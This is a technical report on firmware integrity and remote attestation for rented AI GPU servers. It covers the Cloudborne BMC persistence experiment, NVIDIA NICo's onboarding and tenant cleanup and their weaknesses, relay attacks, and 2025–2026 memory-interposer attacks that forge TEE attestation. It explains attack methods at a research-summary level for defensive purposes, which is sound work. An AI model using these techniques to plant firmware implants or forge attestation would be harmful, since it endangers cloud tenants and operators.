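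**Open firmware** lets operators inspect the code and write their own fixes. An operator that builds OpenBMC itself and holds the BMC's signing key could have repaired the September 2026 login flaws as soon as it had a fix. An operator whose server manufacturer holds the key can read the same code but has to wait for the manufacturer to sign the fix. Boot Guard and Platform Secure Boot create the same obstacle for coreboot. Even a machine that runs coreboot relies on closed start-up code from Intel or AMD. Open code also needs people to review it. The error behind CVE-2026-97631 was in EDK II's public source for 18 years.

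### Transparency logs and outside reviews

A vendor, or someone who has stolen its key, could sign a special version of the firmware and send it to one customer. The signature would be valid, and other customers would never see the file. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a public list and cannot remove entries unnoticed.

The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of this tree. A log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes per proof, so a log with 1,048,576 releases needs 20, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

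A log would have been useful after the MSI leak. An attacker could sign altered firmware with the stolen keys, but its hash would not be in the log. A verifier could compare Boot Guard's measurement of the initial boot block with the log and reject the machine. The machine would still start, because Boot Guard checks only the signature. A log also shows only that the vendor published a release, not that the release is safe. Somebody has to watch the log for entries the vendor did not intend to make.

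Independent reviews examine whether the code is safe. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a vendor hires an approved security company and gives it access to the source code. The vendor receives the full findings, and the public gets a short report, signed by the reviewer, that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists unfixed problems. Customers can benefit from a source code review without seeing the code, and a verifier can check whether a device is running the version that the reviewer examined.

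Each review covers one version, so an urgent fix will usually reach customers before anyone outside the vendor has reviewed it. An operator that accepts only reviewed firmware would have to delay the fix or make an exception. The vendor also pays the reviewer, so a buyer should check which parts of the firmware the review covered. Even a thorough review can miss flaws, as the audits of EDK II's network code did.

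### What large cloud companies do

The largest operators reduce their dependence on vendors by designing parts of the server themselves, such as Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus. Amazon Web Services makes its own Nitro cards, which do the work of a DPU, and its own security chip, which controls changes to the server's firmware.

Apple has gone further in letting outsiders check its server software. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on servers that use Apple's own chips. Apple records each software release in a public transparency log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software is in that log.

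These designs require chip engineers and orders large enough to interest a manufacturer. A smaller operator may be able to negotiate for firmware signed with its own key. ServeTheHome suggests that one manufacturer could supply the same motherboard to several cloud companies with a different signing key for each. The processors would then be locked to the customer instead of the manufacturer, and so would be harder to resell.

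An operator with its own Secure Boot keys may still need suppliers to fix other components. When researchers disclosed earlier BMC flaws, Cloudflare had to ask the manufacturer Quanta which of its firmware versions were vulnerable. Some were, and Cloudflare tested and installed a patch once one was available. Cloudflare's management networks were already closed to the internet, which limited who could reach the vulnerable controllers while it waited.

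## Checking rented AI servers between tenants

A customer who rents a bare-metal server may be able to change the firmware of its baseboard management controller, network cards or drives. When the rental ends, the provider erases the data on the drives and rents the server out again, but erasing the data leaves the firmware unchanged. The provider therefore has to check the firmware between tenants, and in a large fleet it has to do so remotely.

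### The Cloudborne experiment

Eclypsium tested this on IBM's SoftLayer cloud and published the result in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne. The researchers chose a data centre with only a few machines of one type to make it easier to get the same one back. They rented a Supermicro server with the latest BMC firmware and recorded its serial numbers. They then installed a copy of that firmware with one bit changed in a comment in a text file, and added a BMC account with administrator rights. After returning the server, they rented others from a different account until they recognised the original by its serial number.

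IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. The BMC had also kept its logs, from which a new customer could learn what the previous one had done, and its root password had not changed.

The experiment covered one server at one provider, and the altered bit had no effect. But the BMC accepted the altered image through the ordinary update tool, so an attacker could probably have installed a malicious image the same way. The Register (2019) pointed out that Eclypsium sells firmware security products.

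IBM rated the problem as low severity. Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no privileges. An attacker does need administrator rights on the host, which lowers the score to 8.2 under the same formula, but every bare-metal customer has those rights. Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM in September 2018 and had seen no fix by 16 February 2019. IBM then reportedly began to rewrite the firmware between customers. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February.

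Later evidence shows that the attack remains plausible. Supermicro flaws that Binarly reported in 2025 let someone with administrator rights on the host install altered BMC firmware despite a signature check. CISA has also confirmed that attackers have exploited at least one BMC flaw. There appears to be no public report of a criminal leaving an implant for the next tenant, but a provider that does not check its firmware would be unlikely to notice one.

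### How NICo brings a server into service

NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), an open-source management program, is a useful example because NVIDIA documents each step. Version 2.2 was the current release in October 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists "the machine is untrustworthy" as a design principle.

NVIDIA's *Ingesting Hosts* describes how a new server enters the pool:

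1. The operator registers the server's chassis serial number, the network address of its BMC and the factory password. NICo ignores machines that are not on this list.
2. The BMC asks for an IP address. NICo assigns one, logs in over Redfish, takes an inventory and replaces the factory password.
3. NICo updates host firmware that is below a minimum version, then uses serial numbers to match each DPU to its host.
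4. It configures Secure Boot on the DPU, installs the DPU's operating system and restarts the host.
5. The host boots a small system called the discovery image, which contains an agent named Scout. Scout asks NICo to register the machine.
6. If the operator has enabled attestation, NICo replies with a TPM challenge. Scout returns the solution and the PCR values.
7. If the checks succeed, NICo issues the certificates that Scout needs for almost all further communication.
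8. NICo compares the hardware with the expected configuration, runs any tests the operator has enabled and marks the host as ready.

For step 6, NVIDIA requires the operator to install the TPM manufacturer's root certificate by hand. NICo usually shows a download link, but a person has to decide whether the source is reputable. If attestation fails, Scout gets no certificates and retries every minute for up to ten years, so the server stays out of the pool until someone intervenes.

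NICo groups servers into profiles by manufacturer, product name and UEFI version. Each profile can have several bundles, which are sets of approved PCR values. A new report passes if it matches a bundle for its profile. Otherwise NICo looks for a rule that lets it create a bundle from the report. If there is no such rule, the server waits in the PendingBundle state.

### What happens when a tenant leaves

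When a customer releases a server, NICo restarts it into the discovery image and moves the DPU back to the provider's own network. If attestation is on, NICo measures the host again before cleaning it. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* lists the next steps as securely erasing the drives, checking the memory, removing InfiniBand network settings and taking a new hardware inventory. A host whose NVMe drives fail to erase does not return to the pool.

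Some of these checks depend on the firmware they are supposed to protect against. The memory check passes if the UEFI variable used to request a memory overwrite is set to 1, even if the firmware never overwrites the memory. A drive's own firmware erases its data, so malicious firmware could report success and keep the data. To reduce this risk, NVIDIA requires drives that accept only signed firmware and block downgrades to older versions.

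NICo relies mainly on preventing the customer from reaching the BMC. It disables the system interface and its equivalents on the host, and blocks the host's network route to the BMC. Customers use the server's console through a separate service that checks whether they are the current tenant. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* says NICo also locks the UEFI settings during a rental. An operator can turn this lockdown off for individual hosts, so a provider should check for exceptions.

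The table applies these measures to the four things Eclypsium examined.

| Finding in Cloudborne | NICo's protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Altered BMC firmware survived | The customer cannot reach the BMC, and the operator checks firmware versions at release | An altered image with the right version number would pass |
| The provider removed the extra BMC account | The customer cannot reach the BMC to add one | The return checklist has no separate check for extra accounts |
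| The root password stayed the same | NVIDIA added password changes for vacant machines in version 2.1 | NICo uses one BMC password for a whole site |
| BMC logs remained | The next customer cannot reach the BMC to read them | The return checklist does not include clearing them |

NICo would therefore probably have prevented the Cloudborne change, but might not have detected it if the customer had found another way into the BMC. Rewriting all the firmware would remove most implants, but NVIDIA lists this only as a manual procedure for sites whose policy requires it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* gives cloud operators stricter advice, calling it critical to return the firmware on every device to a known good state between tenants. It also says that cleaning is one reason bare metal costs more than virtual machines, and that virtual machines are sufficient for most customers.

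### When the first measurements become the reference

NVIDIA calls NICo's approach "trust on first use". The software treats a server as uncompromised when the server first reports its measurements, and uses those measurements as the approved values. This lets an operator start without reference values from the manufacturer, which are often unavailable for a complete host.

The method can detect changes that a customer makes later, but not anything that was already there, such as altered firmware from the supply chain or a PKfail test key. A provider that installs NICo on an existing fleet takes on more risk, because earlier customers have used those machines.

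The Dell server in NVIDIA's sample log had Secure Boot off. It also had DMA protection off, which limits the memory that devices can access directly during start-up. The log may come from a test machine, since NVIDIA's hardware requirements call for Secure Boot. But if an operator approved that report with PCR 7 included, both weak settings would become part of the approved values. NICo would not check either setting if the operator left PCR 7 out.

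An operator can avoid this by reading the event log before approving the first report for each profile. The log should show that Secure Boot is on and that the certificates belong to the expected companies. NICo can also export approved values from one site and import them at another, so a new server has to match machines from an earlier delivery. If two supposedly identical servers differ, the operator should investigate both, because the compromised one may have reported first.

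### Automatic approval

In NVIDIA's onboarding guide, the operator registers the servers (step 1 above), then immediately runs a command that approves all waiting machines based on PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. The command creates a permanent rule, so it also covers every later report. In its guide to measured boot, NVIDIA describes the same rule as a way to "accept anything" and advises caution.

Under this rule, when a server has altered UEFI firmware, NICo finds no matching bundle, creates one from the altered values and lets the server continue. If an operator followed the onboarding guide and never removed the rule, attestation would be switched on but would not enforce PCR values.

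The four registers are also a poor basis for a stricter policy. On NVIDIA's sample server, PCRs 3 and 6 contain only separators, and PCR 5 records little more than the hand-over to the operating system. PCR 0 does cover the motherboard's firmware. However, NVIDIA says measured boot in NICo is meant to confirm that the discovery image stays the same from one boot to the next, and PCRs 4 and 11 hold the measurements of that image. An altered discovery image could therefore pass even if NICo required all four registers to match exactly.

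NVIDIA may have left those registers out because every new release of the discovery image would change their values across the whole fleet. An operator could handle that by approving the new values once, on a test server, before the release.

Even with automatic approval, the TPM challenge should still reject a machine without a genuine TPM, and NICo stores each report for later investigation. An operator could keep the automatic approval rule for a trial period, use the stored reports to find which registers are stable, and then delete the rule. NVIDIA also offers narrower rules that approve one machine or one profile only once.

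### One changed register after an update

Suppose a provider has identical GPU servers with UEFI version 2.7, and its approved bundle covers PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 7. Customers return two servers, A and B, which report the following values, shortened here to two characters.

| | Approved for version 2.7 | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported UEFI version | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| PCR 0 | 3a | 9c | 5e |
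| PCR 2 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| PCR 4 | d8 | d8 | d8 |
| PCR 7 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without an automatic rule, both servers end up in PendingBundle. Server A's new version number puts it in a new profile, which has no bundle yet. Server B is still in the old profile, but its PCR 0 does not match.

The maintenance record shows that the provider updated server A to version 2.8 before the last rental. An update normally changes PCR 0, so 9c is plausible, but the record does not show that it is the right value. The customer might have altered the firmware after the update. The operator can approve the report immediately and return the expensive machine to service, or keep the machine idle while someone checks the value.

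A reasonable check is to install version 2.8 from the manufacturer's signed file on a spare server that no customer has used. If the spare also reports 9c in PCR 0, the operator can turn its report into the bundle for the new profile. Server A will then pass at its next attempt, as will every other server that receives the update correctly. If the spare reports a different value, the operator needs to investigate server A. Measuring the spare before the rollout would have been easier, and no server would have had to wait.

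Server B should stay out of service because its version has not changed and no maintenance record explains the new value. A changed hardware component or setting should usually appear in a register other than PCR 0, although manufacturers differ in what they put there. The operator should compare B's event log with a healthy server's to find the entry that differs, save a copy of the flash contents, and then rewrite the chip from outside the host.

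With the permanent rule from the onboarding guide, NICo would have approved both servers without asking anyone.

Once the whole fleet has version 2.8, the operator should also withdraw the old bundle, because a server rolled back to version 2.7 would otherwise still pass. NVIDIA's API reference page *ManagedHostState* lists separate failure causes for retired and revoked measurements, so NICo can reject values it once accepted.

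NICo's automatic updates apply only to healthy servers without a tenant. This avoids interrupting a customer's training run, but a server on a long rental may keep vulnerable firmware for months unless the provider arranges downtime.

### The DPU and other parts outside measured boot

NICo does not apply measured boot to DPUs because they have no TPM. NVIDIA also warns that measured boot is unsuitable for monitoring firmware other than UEFI, which excludes the firmware on the BMC, the GPUs and the ConnectX cards.

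The DPU is the most serious omission, because NICo relies on it to keep customers' networks apart. An agent on the card reports its software version, configuration and health. NVIDIA's *Managed Host State Diagrams* says that NICo uses these reports and does not independently verify how the hardware forwards traffic. The reports can reveal a failed update or a lost connection, but an attacker who controlled the card could falsify them.

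NICo partly compensates by installing the DPU's operating system itself when a server enters service and again when the server leaves the fleet for good. The normal release process between customers does not reinstall it. A provider could add this step, but turnaround would take longer. Reinstalling removes changes to the operating system, but it relies on the DPU's lower-level firmware to install and start the new image correctly.

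BlueField-3 can supply the missing evidence about that firmware through SPDM, which does not need a TPM. NVIDIA provides the signed measurements over Redfish, which NICo already uses to manage the card. A provider could request them after each release and compare them with the published values and the card's own baseline. Together, this check and a reinstallation would cover the firmware and the operating system.

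NICo appears to be moving in this direction. The same programming reference lists optional SPDM attestation after a customer leaves and a separate SPDM check before the next one arrives. It describes only two steps, requesting the measurements and waiting for the result. It does not identify the devices or the reference values, so a provider should confirm both before relying on this check to cover the DPU.

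### What other cloud operators publish

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* recommends pairing an individual processor in a server with a root of trust that measures the first changeable code the processor runs. Later code should also be measured and the result reported to a root of trust before that code starts. If a provider did this for every processor, the BMC and the DPU would each produce their own evidence. Google's Titan chip, which verifies boot firmware before the main processor starts, is consistent with this approach. However, the recommendation does not show which processors in a particular Google server already work this way.

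Amazon relies more on prevention. On its bare-metal machines, the Nitro security chip stops the customer's processor from writing to the motherboard's firmware. This addresses the Cloudborne problem earlier than a check at release would, because the customer cannot leave a change behind. NICo's restrictions have the same aim, but they depend on settings in many manufacturers' BMCs and UEFI firmware, while Amazon designs the chip and the surrounding cards itself.

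Microsoft's Azure is closer to NICo. Its Host Attestation Service compares TPM measurements from each physical host with a policy before the host can run customers' work, and Azure isolates hosts that fail. Most Azure customers rent virtual machines and have no administrator rights on the physical host, so they have fewer ways to change its firmware than bare-metal customers do.

In both NICo and Azure, the operator's own system judges the evidence. A bare-metal customer can run some checks independently, because administrator rights normally include access to the host's TPM. The customer can request a TPM quote at the start of the rental and compare PCR 0 across several rented servers of the same model, or with values from the provider. On a NICo server, the customer can't check the BMC or the DPU in this way, because the provider has to block access to them to protect the next tenant. The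 provider would have to pass on signed measurements of those two.

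## What a valid attestation does not prove

An attacker could control a GPU server even if its attestation is valid. A company that rents the server might check it before loading a model and find that the certificates lead back to the manufacturers, the signature covers the company's nonce, and every hash matches an approved release, all while the attacker controls the machine.

Some customers add confidential computing, which runs a program or virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and should keep the hypervisor out of it. Intel offers SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, and AMD offers SEV-SNP for virtual machines. A TEE has its own attestation report, in which the processor signs a hash of the protected memory's initial contents, called a launch measurement. These reports have the same gaps as TPM quotes,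 and since 2025 researchers have forged them with cheap equipment.

### Code exploited after the measurement

If an attacker exploits a flaw in code an hour after the machine measured it, nothing extends the register again, so a second quote would contain a new nonce and a valid signature over the old values. A compromised BMC can run for months while still producing valid quotes.

Some attacks leave the measured code unchanged. *SKYFALL* describes a way for privileged software on an AMD host to recover data that a running SEV-SNP virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The virtual machine's launch measurement remains correct during the attack. AMD assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-40671.

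The most direct defence is to hash the running code again at intervals. The component that does this must be out of the attacker's reach, for example on a separate security core, or the attacker's code could return the old hash. A verifier can request SPDM measurements repeatedly, but the device may return the values from boot instead of hashing its memory each time, so an operator should ask the manufacturer which it does. Re-measurement also works only for memory that should never change, so it would miss an attacker who alters a setting or a password.

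A valid attestation can also miss an attack that happens between measurements. If an attack lasts d minutes and leaves nothing behind, and the verifier measures every T minutes, the chance of catching it is about d/T. A ten-minute attack therefore has a one in six chance of coinciding with an hourly check. Measuring every ten minutes should catch it, but 10,000 servers with 20 devices each would then need 1.2 million measurements an hour.

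There appear to be no published figures on how often repeated measurement catches intrusions on servers, or how much it slows AI workloads. Research has begun on specific attacks. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) examines Rowhammer, in which software flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

A cheaper option is to shorten the time between measurement and use. The operator can restart and measure a server just before each sensitive job, and the key server can issue keys that expire after a few hours. However, the attacker can return after the restart if the flaw is still there. Restarts also leave hardware idle, and a training run that lasts for weeks has to stop and resume from a saved copy.

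### Approved firmware with a known flaw

Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) covers 19 vulnerabilities in AMD EPYC platforms, three of them rated high. Some affect SEV-SNP or the IOMMU. Every affected board in four generations needed new UEFI firmware, and Supermicro was still testing the updates when it published the bulletin. A server running the previous, vulnerable release would have matched the manufacturer's reference values that day.

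The best defence is for the operator to raise the minimum firmware version after each serious fix and set a deadline after which the verifier rejects older releases. If 300 of 1,000 servers miss the deadline, the operator has to take them out of service or knowingly keep accepting firmware with the flaw.

An AMD processor derives its attestation signing key from a secret seed in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so old firmware should not be able to obtain the key for a new version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers defeated this protection on EPYC Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors, using only software. They exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on AMD's security processor, then read the seed through a fuse controller that did not restrict access properly.

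Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any version, including one that fixes the flaw. As with a leaked DICE device secret, a firmware update cannot undo the theft. A cautious verifier would have to reject any chip that an attacker might have reached, and the owner would have to replace it.

### Evidence relayed from a healthy machine

A fresh nonce does not stop a compromised server from passing the verifier's request to a healthy server of the same model and returning that server's answer.

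A valid attestation does not by itself prove that the client's encrypted connection ends at the attested server. Attested TLS tries to ensure this by linking the evidence to the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that, in a study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, none of seven ways to make that link stopped a relay attack, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The weakness, listed as CVE-2026-33697 and rated high severity, affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media attributes it to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than server location.

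A stronger defence is to record which TPM, processor and network card certificates belong to each server, and to reject any others. An operator can also release keys only to the network port where a particular server should be. This limits where an attacker can use a stolen certificate key, but it is not enough by itself, because a compromised server on the right port can still present evidence from elsewhere.

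Someone has to update these records whenever a technician moves a server or replaces a motherboard, or the verifier will reject healthy machines. A cloud customer also has to get the records from the provider, so they don't help if the customer suspects the provider itself.

### Components that report nothing

Many parts of a server have their own firmware but cannot attest to it. Power supplies and programmable logic chips, for example, often have no way to sign evidence. NVIDIA's attestation guide for network devices does cover its BlueField-3 and ConnectX cards and the NVLink6 switch chip, which links GPUs.

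An attacker can also block reports from a component that normally sends them. If the verifier appraises only the evidence it receives and treats a missing report as a network fault, the attack can go undetected.

The verifier should keep a list of the components in each server and reject the server if any of them fails to respond. This reduces availability somewhat, because one unreliable card can take eight GPUs out of service. To limit the damage that parts unable to attest could do, the operator has to use the IOMMU and encrypt data that passes through those parts.

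In Protected PCIe mode, an NVIDIA configuration for confidential work across several GPUs, NVLink traffic between GPUs is unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that an attacker with physical access could compromise this traffic. It adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary.

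### A compromised verifier

The key server relies on the verifier's result, so an attacker who controls the verifier can approve any machine. Adding the hash of one malicious firmware image to the approved list would be enough, and might look like routine maintenance.

For GPUs, NVIDIA offers a remote attestation service that appraises evidence, a second service that supplies reference values and a third that reports whether a certificate has been revoked. A customer who uses all three depends on one company for the verdict and for everything needed to check it. There appears to be no public report of attackers taking over such a verifier, so the risk is hard to estimate.

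The best protection is to run two verifiers with separate administrators and, ideally, different software, and to have the key server require approval from both. This reduces availability. If each verifier works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both work about 99.8% of the time, and expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. The two verifiers also share a weakness if they take reference values from the same manufacturer.

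### The 2025 attacks on memory buses

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It runs no firmware that the server measures, so it does not appear in any attestation report. In 2025 two research teams used interposers in three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs).

All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

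While the key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose 0 encrypts to 5b and 1 encrypts to c4 at one address. Someone who learns these two pairs and then sees 5b, c4, c4 appear there in turn can read the data as 0, 1, 1 without the key. The encryption also doesn't depend on time, so an old ciphertext put back at its address still decrypts correctly.

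| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Guarantees affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Custom board, under $50 | DDR4 | SGX memory and attestation keys on third-generation Xeon; SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | Passive interposer and analyser, about $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX attestation keys on third-generation Xeon |
| TEE.fail | Second-hand equipment, under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX and TDX attestation keys on newer Xeons; secrets inside SEV-SNP virtual machines on Zen 5 |

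The figures for the first two come from Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so an attacker can read or replace encrypted data through the second address. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that the earlier BadRAM attack did this by making a memory module report a false size. Intel and AMD responded with checks at start-up. Battering RAM uses a board that behaves normally during those checks and changes the addresses later.

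The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe encrypted memory and do not alter it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched encrypted memory while an Intel processor produced one signature. By matching repeated ciphertexts, they recovered the provisioning key, which Intel certifies and which in turn certifies a machine's attestation keys. They could then sign false SGX and TDX reports on any computer. The processor they took the key from was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status.

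*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also says that the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and that the forgery still verified at the highest trust level. A verifier with strict reference values would have rejected those measurements, but the attacker could just as easily have signed the approved ones.

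The result on AMD was narrower. The team extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine, despite a Zen 5 feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. They do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

### Consequences for GPU attestation

NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a TEE in the host's processor. The GPU signs a report about itself, and software in the TEE must ensure that the customer's work runs on that GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report and presented GPU evidence from a different computer as their own, which did not require stealing a GPU key. Both attestations passed while they ran a notebook server and a chatbot interface without TEE protection.

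A customer who accepts borrowed evidence could send model weights to an unprotected machine after a successful check. A verifier that recorded which GPUs belong with which processor should detect this, as with other relay attacks. Outsiders can do little to check the rest of the design, because the system is proprietary, complex and hard to inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

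### How the manufacturers replied

Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption does not protect against attackers with an interposer, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE. It recommended a cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors but did not change Intel's position.

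AMD took the same view in two bulletins and promised a fix in neither. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) responds to Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail. NVIDIA's position is less clearly documented, although the forum reply about NVLink also accepts that physical access defeats some protections.

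A fix would require new hardware. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode. An older version of SGX for PCs resisted these attacks because it changed an input to the encryption at every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes, while the server version handles up to a terabyte.

Much of the difficulty comes from the difference in scale. To detect old data, a processor needs a counter or something similar for each block of memory, and it has to protect the counters too. With 64-byte blocks, 512 megabytes needs about 8 million counters and a terabyte about 17 billion. Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic for now.

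### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026 another team published DDRop, an attack that exploits the missing protection against old data. Its interposer makes a memory module discard a write without alerting the processor, which later reads the previous value as if it were current. The parts cost $159 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026), and the interposer takes minutes to install. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice.

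On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with the measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false value. They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original data. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode blocks the attack on the other customer's machine but not the forged measurement, so anyone who relies on attestation can still be deceived.

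DDRop was the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Besides the interposer, the attacker needs control of the server's software, which a cloud operator already has.

Other attacks need no physical access to the machine, so locked doors and cameras do not prevent them. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which malicious host software changes the routing inside an AMD processor so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The security processor's start-up checks still pass, but the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory is never set up properly. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or obtain valid attestation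 reports for false measurements. An earlier attack, *Fabricked* (2026), exploited the same routing system, which applied its rules for devices before its rules for memory, contrary to AMD's documentation.

### Protecting the operator and protecting the customer

An AI company that runs its own data centre uses attestation mainly to defend against outsiders. To install an interposer there, an attacker must get past the company's locks, cameras and staff, or tamper with the server before delivery. The company decides how much to spend on preventing this.

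A customer who wants protection from the operator has none of that control. The operator controls the locks, employs the technicians and can take a server out of its rack for an afternoon. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention government-compelled access. An attack that costs $159 and takes minutes is a modest problem in the company's own data centre, but it removes much of the reason for using a TEE to protect against an operator.

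The manufacturers' statements leave physical security to whoever runs the building, so they suit the first situation. Chuang and colleagues found many applications built for the second. For example, some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own machine if its attestation passes, so an attacker can carry out the attack at home.

### Binding keys to a known place

Since TEE.fail, several of these networks have begun to check where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe one version that confirms the machine is in a secure cloud data centre and a stricter one that accepts only individual processors on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying confidential virtual machines to a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines under its physical protection. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the processors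 they control.

Suppose a customer accepts only the 500 processors on a provider's list. A key extracted from a second-hand server fails the check, even though Intel's certificate for it is valid, but a key that the provider's technician extracted from one of the 500 passes. The list therefore protects the customer from strangers with stolen keys, but the customer still has to trust the provider to guard its servers, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

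An independent auditor could inspect the site and maintain the list, but this would require regular visits and slow down hardware replacement. Evidence for location checks so far comes mostly from proposals and early deployments, so how reliable such lists will be in a large fleet is unclear. At a minimum, the provider has to remove a processor from the list before selling it, and the customer has to fetch the current list each time it releases a key.
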